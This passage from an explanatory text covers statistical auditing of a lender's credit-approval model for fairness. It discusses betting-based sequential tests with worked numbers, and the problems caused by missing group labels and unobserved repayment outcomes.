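If the lender repeated an ordinary statistical test every month, the chance of a false alarm would grow with each test. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that the lender can check after every decision and stop at any time.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the approval gap is within the limit. Imagine a bettor who starts with wealth of 1. At each step the lender takes one decision from each group, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

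$$1+\lambda\,(f_A-f_B-0.05),$$

where f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the decisions are known. With λ = 0.2, wealth grows by 19 per cent if the lender approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B. It falls by 21 per cent in the opposite case and by 1 per cent if both get the same decision.

If A's approval rate exceeds B's by at most 0.05, the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the betting continues (Ville's inequality). An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5 per cent. To cover gaps in both directions, the bettor plays a second game with the groups swapped, which raises the threshold for each game to 40.

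Chugg and colleagues adjust λ automatically from past results. Their general formula allows negative bets, but the lender must exclude these when it uses a tolerance, because a negative bet would make money when the gap is well within the limit and could set off a false alarm.

Detecting a small violation can take a long time, because the expected time grows roughly as 1/(gap − limit)². In the lender's example, where the gap has risen to 0.08, even the best fixed bet would need about 3,800 applicants from each group to reach 40. If B makes up a fifth of applicants, that is about 19,000 applications in total. A gap of 0.15 would need about 320 applicants per group.

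The test remains valid when the population or the model changes over time. If a lasting violation begins after n steps, the bound on the expected detection time is n plus a term like the one above, so earlier periods of compliance do not delay detection much. The test may miss a violation that soon disappears.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with a repeated permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. On credit, census and insurance data, repeating the permutation test without correcting for the repetition sometimes raised the false-alarm rate above one half. A corrected version usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and betting again did better. But they give the unfair model's gap as about 1.1, which is impossible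 for predictions between 0 and 1, so it's unclear how large a change the test detected.

An alarm is evidence that the constraint has failed at some point. If there is no alarm, the lender still needs a new safety test on recent applicants to get evidence that the constraint holds. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), by contrast, an auditor queries a deployed classifier one case at a time from a fixed pool of held-out records. Repeating such an audit could reveal that the lender had altered its classifier, but not the change in B's applicant mix, because the pool would stay the same.

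### Missing groups and outcomes

All of these checks on the approval gap require each applicant's group, which many lenders don't record. Lenders can guess it from names or addresses, but errors in the guesses make the groups look more alike. Suppose the true approval rates are 0.40 for group A and 0.32 for group B, B makes up a fifth of applicants, and the guess is right for 85 per cent of people in each group. Even if the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured gap is only about 0.044. The lender would conclude that the gap was within the limit of 0.05 when it was actually 0.08, and more records would make the lender more confident in this wrong conclusion.

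Checking equal opportunity also requires repayment outcomes, which the lender usually has only for the people it approved. In the earlier example, the classifier approved 64 creditworthy applicants in B and refused 110 people. B's true positive rate is 80 per cent if 16 of those refused were creditworthy and 62 per cent if 40 were, but the lender's repayment records are the same in both cases. Outcomes also arrive late because a borrower may take years to repay, so the lender learns about decisions it made under earlier conditions.

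Asiaee and Aryan show how to estimate some of what is missing if only the creditworthy share of each group has changed. In their setting the true and false positive rates carry over from the old data, so a group's new approval rate reveals its new creditworthy share:

$$\text{creditworthy share}=\frac{\text{approval rate}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}}.$$

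If B's approval rate falls from 45 to 39 per cent, with true and false positive rates of 80 and 22 per cent, the formula gives a creditworthy share of about 30 per cent. The lender can then correct its credit scores and choose new approval thresholds that restore demographic parity, without waiting to see who repays. For B, the correction multiplies the odds of being creditworthy by (0.3/0.7)/(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.64, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.39.

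But approvals may have fallen for another reason. If more of B's applicants are self-employed but just as many are creditworthy, the approval rate could fall by the same amount, and the formula would wrongly indicate a drop in creditworthiness. The two explanations can't be told apart from approval decisions alone.

The lender could get more direct evidence by approving a random tenth of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. With 110 refusals in B, that means 11 extra loans. If 16 of the 110 are creditworthy, only one or two of those loans would go to creditworthy people. The lender would therefore need many such rounds to estimate B's true positive rate with any precision, and it would lose money on most of the loans.
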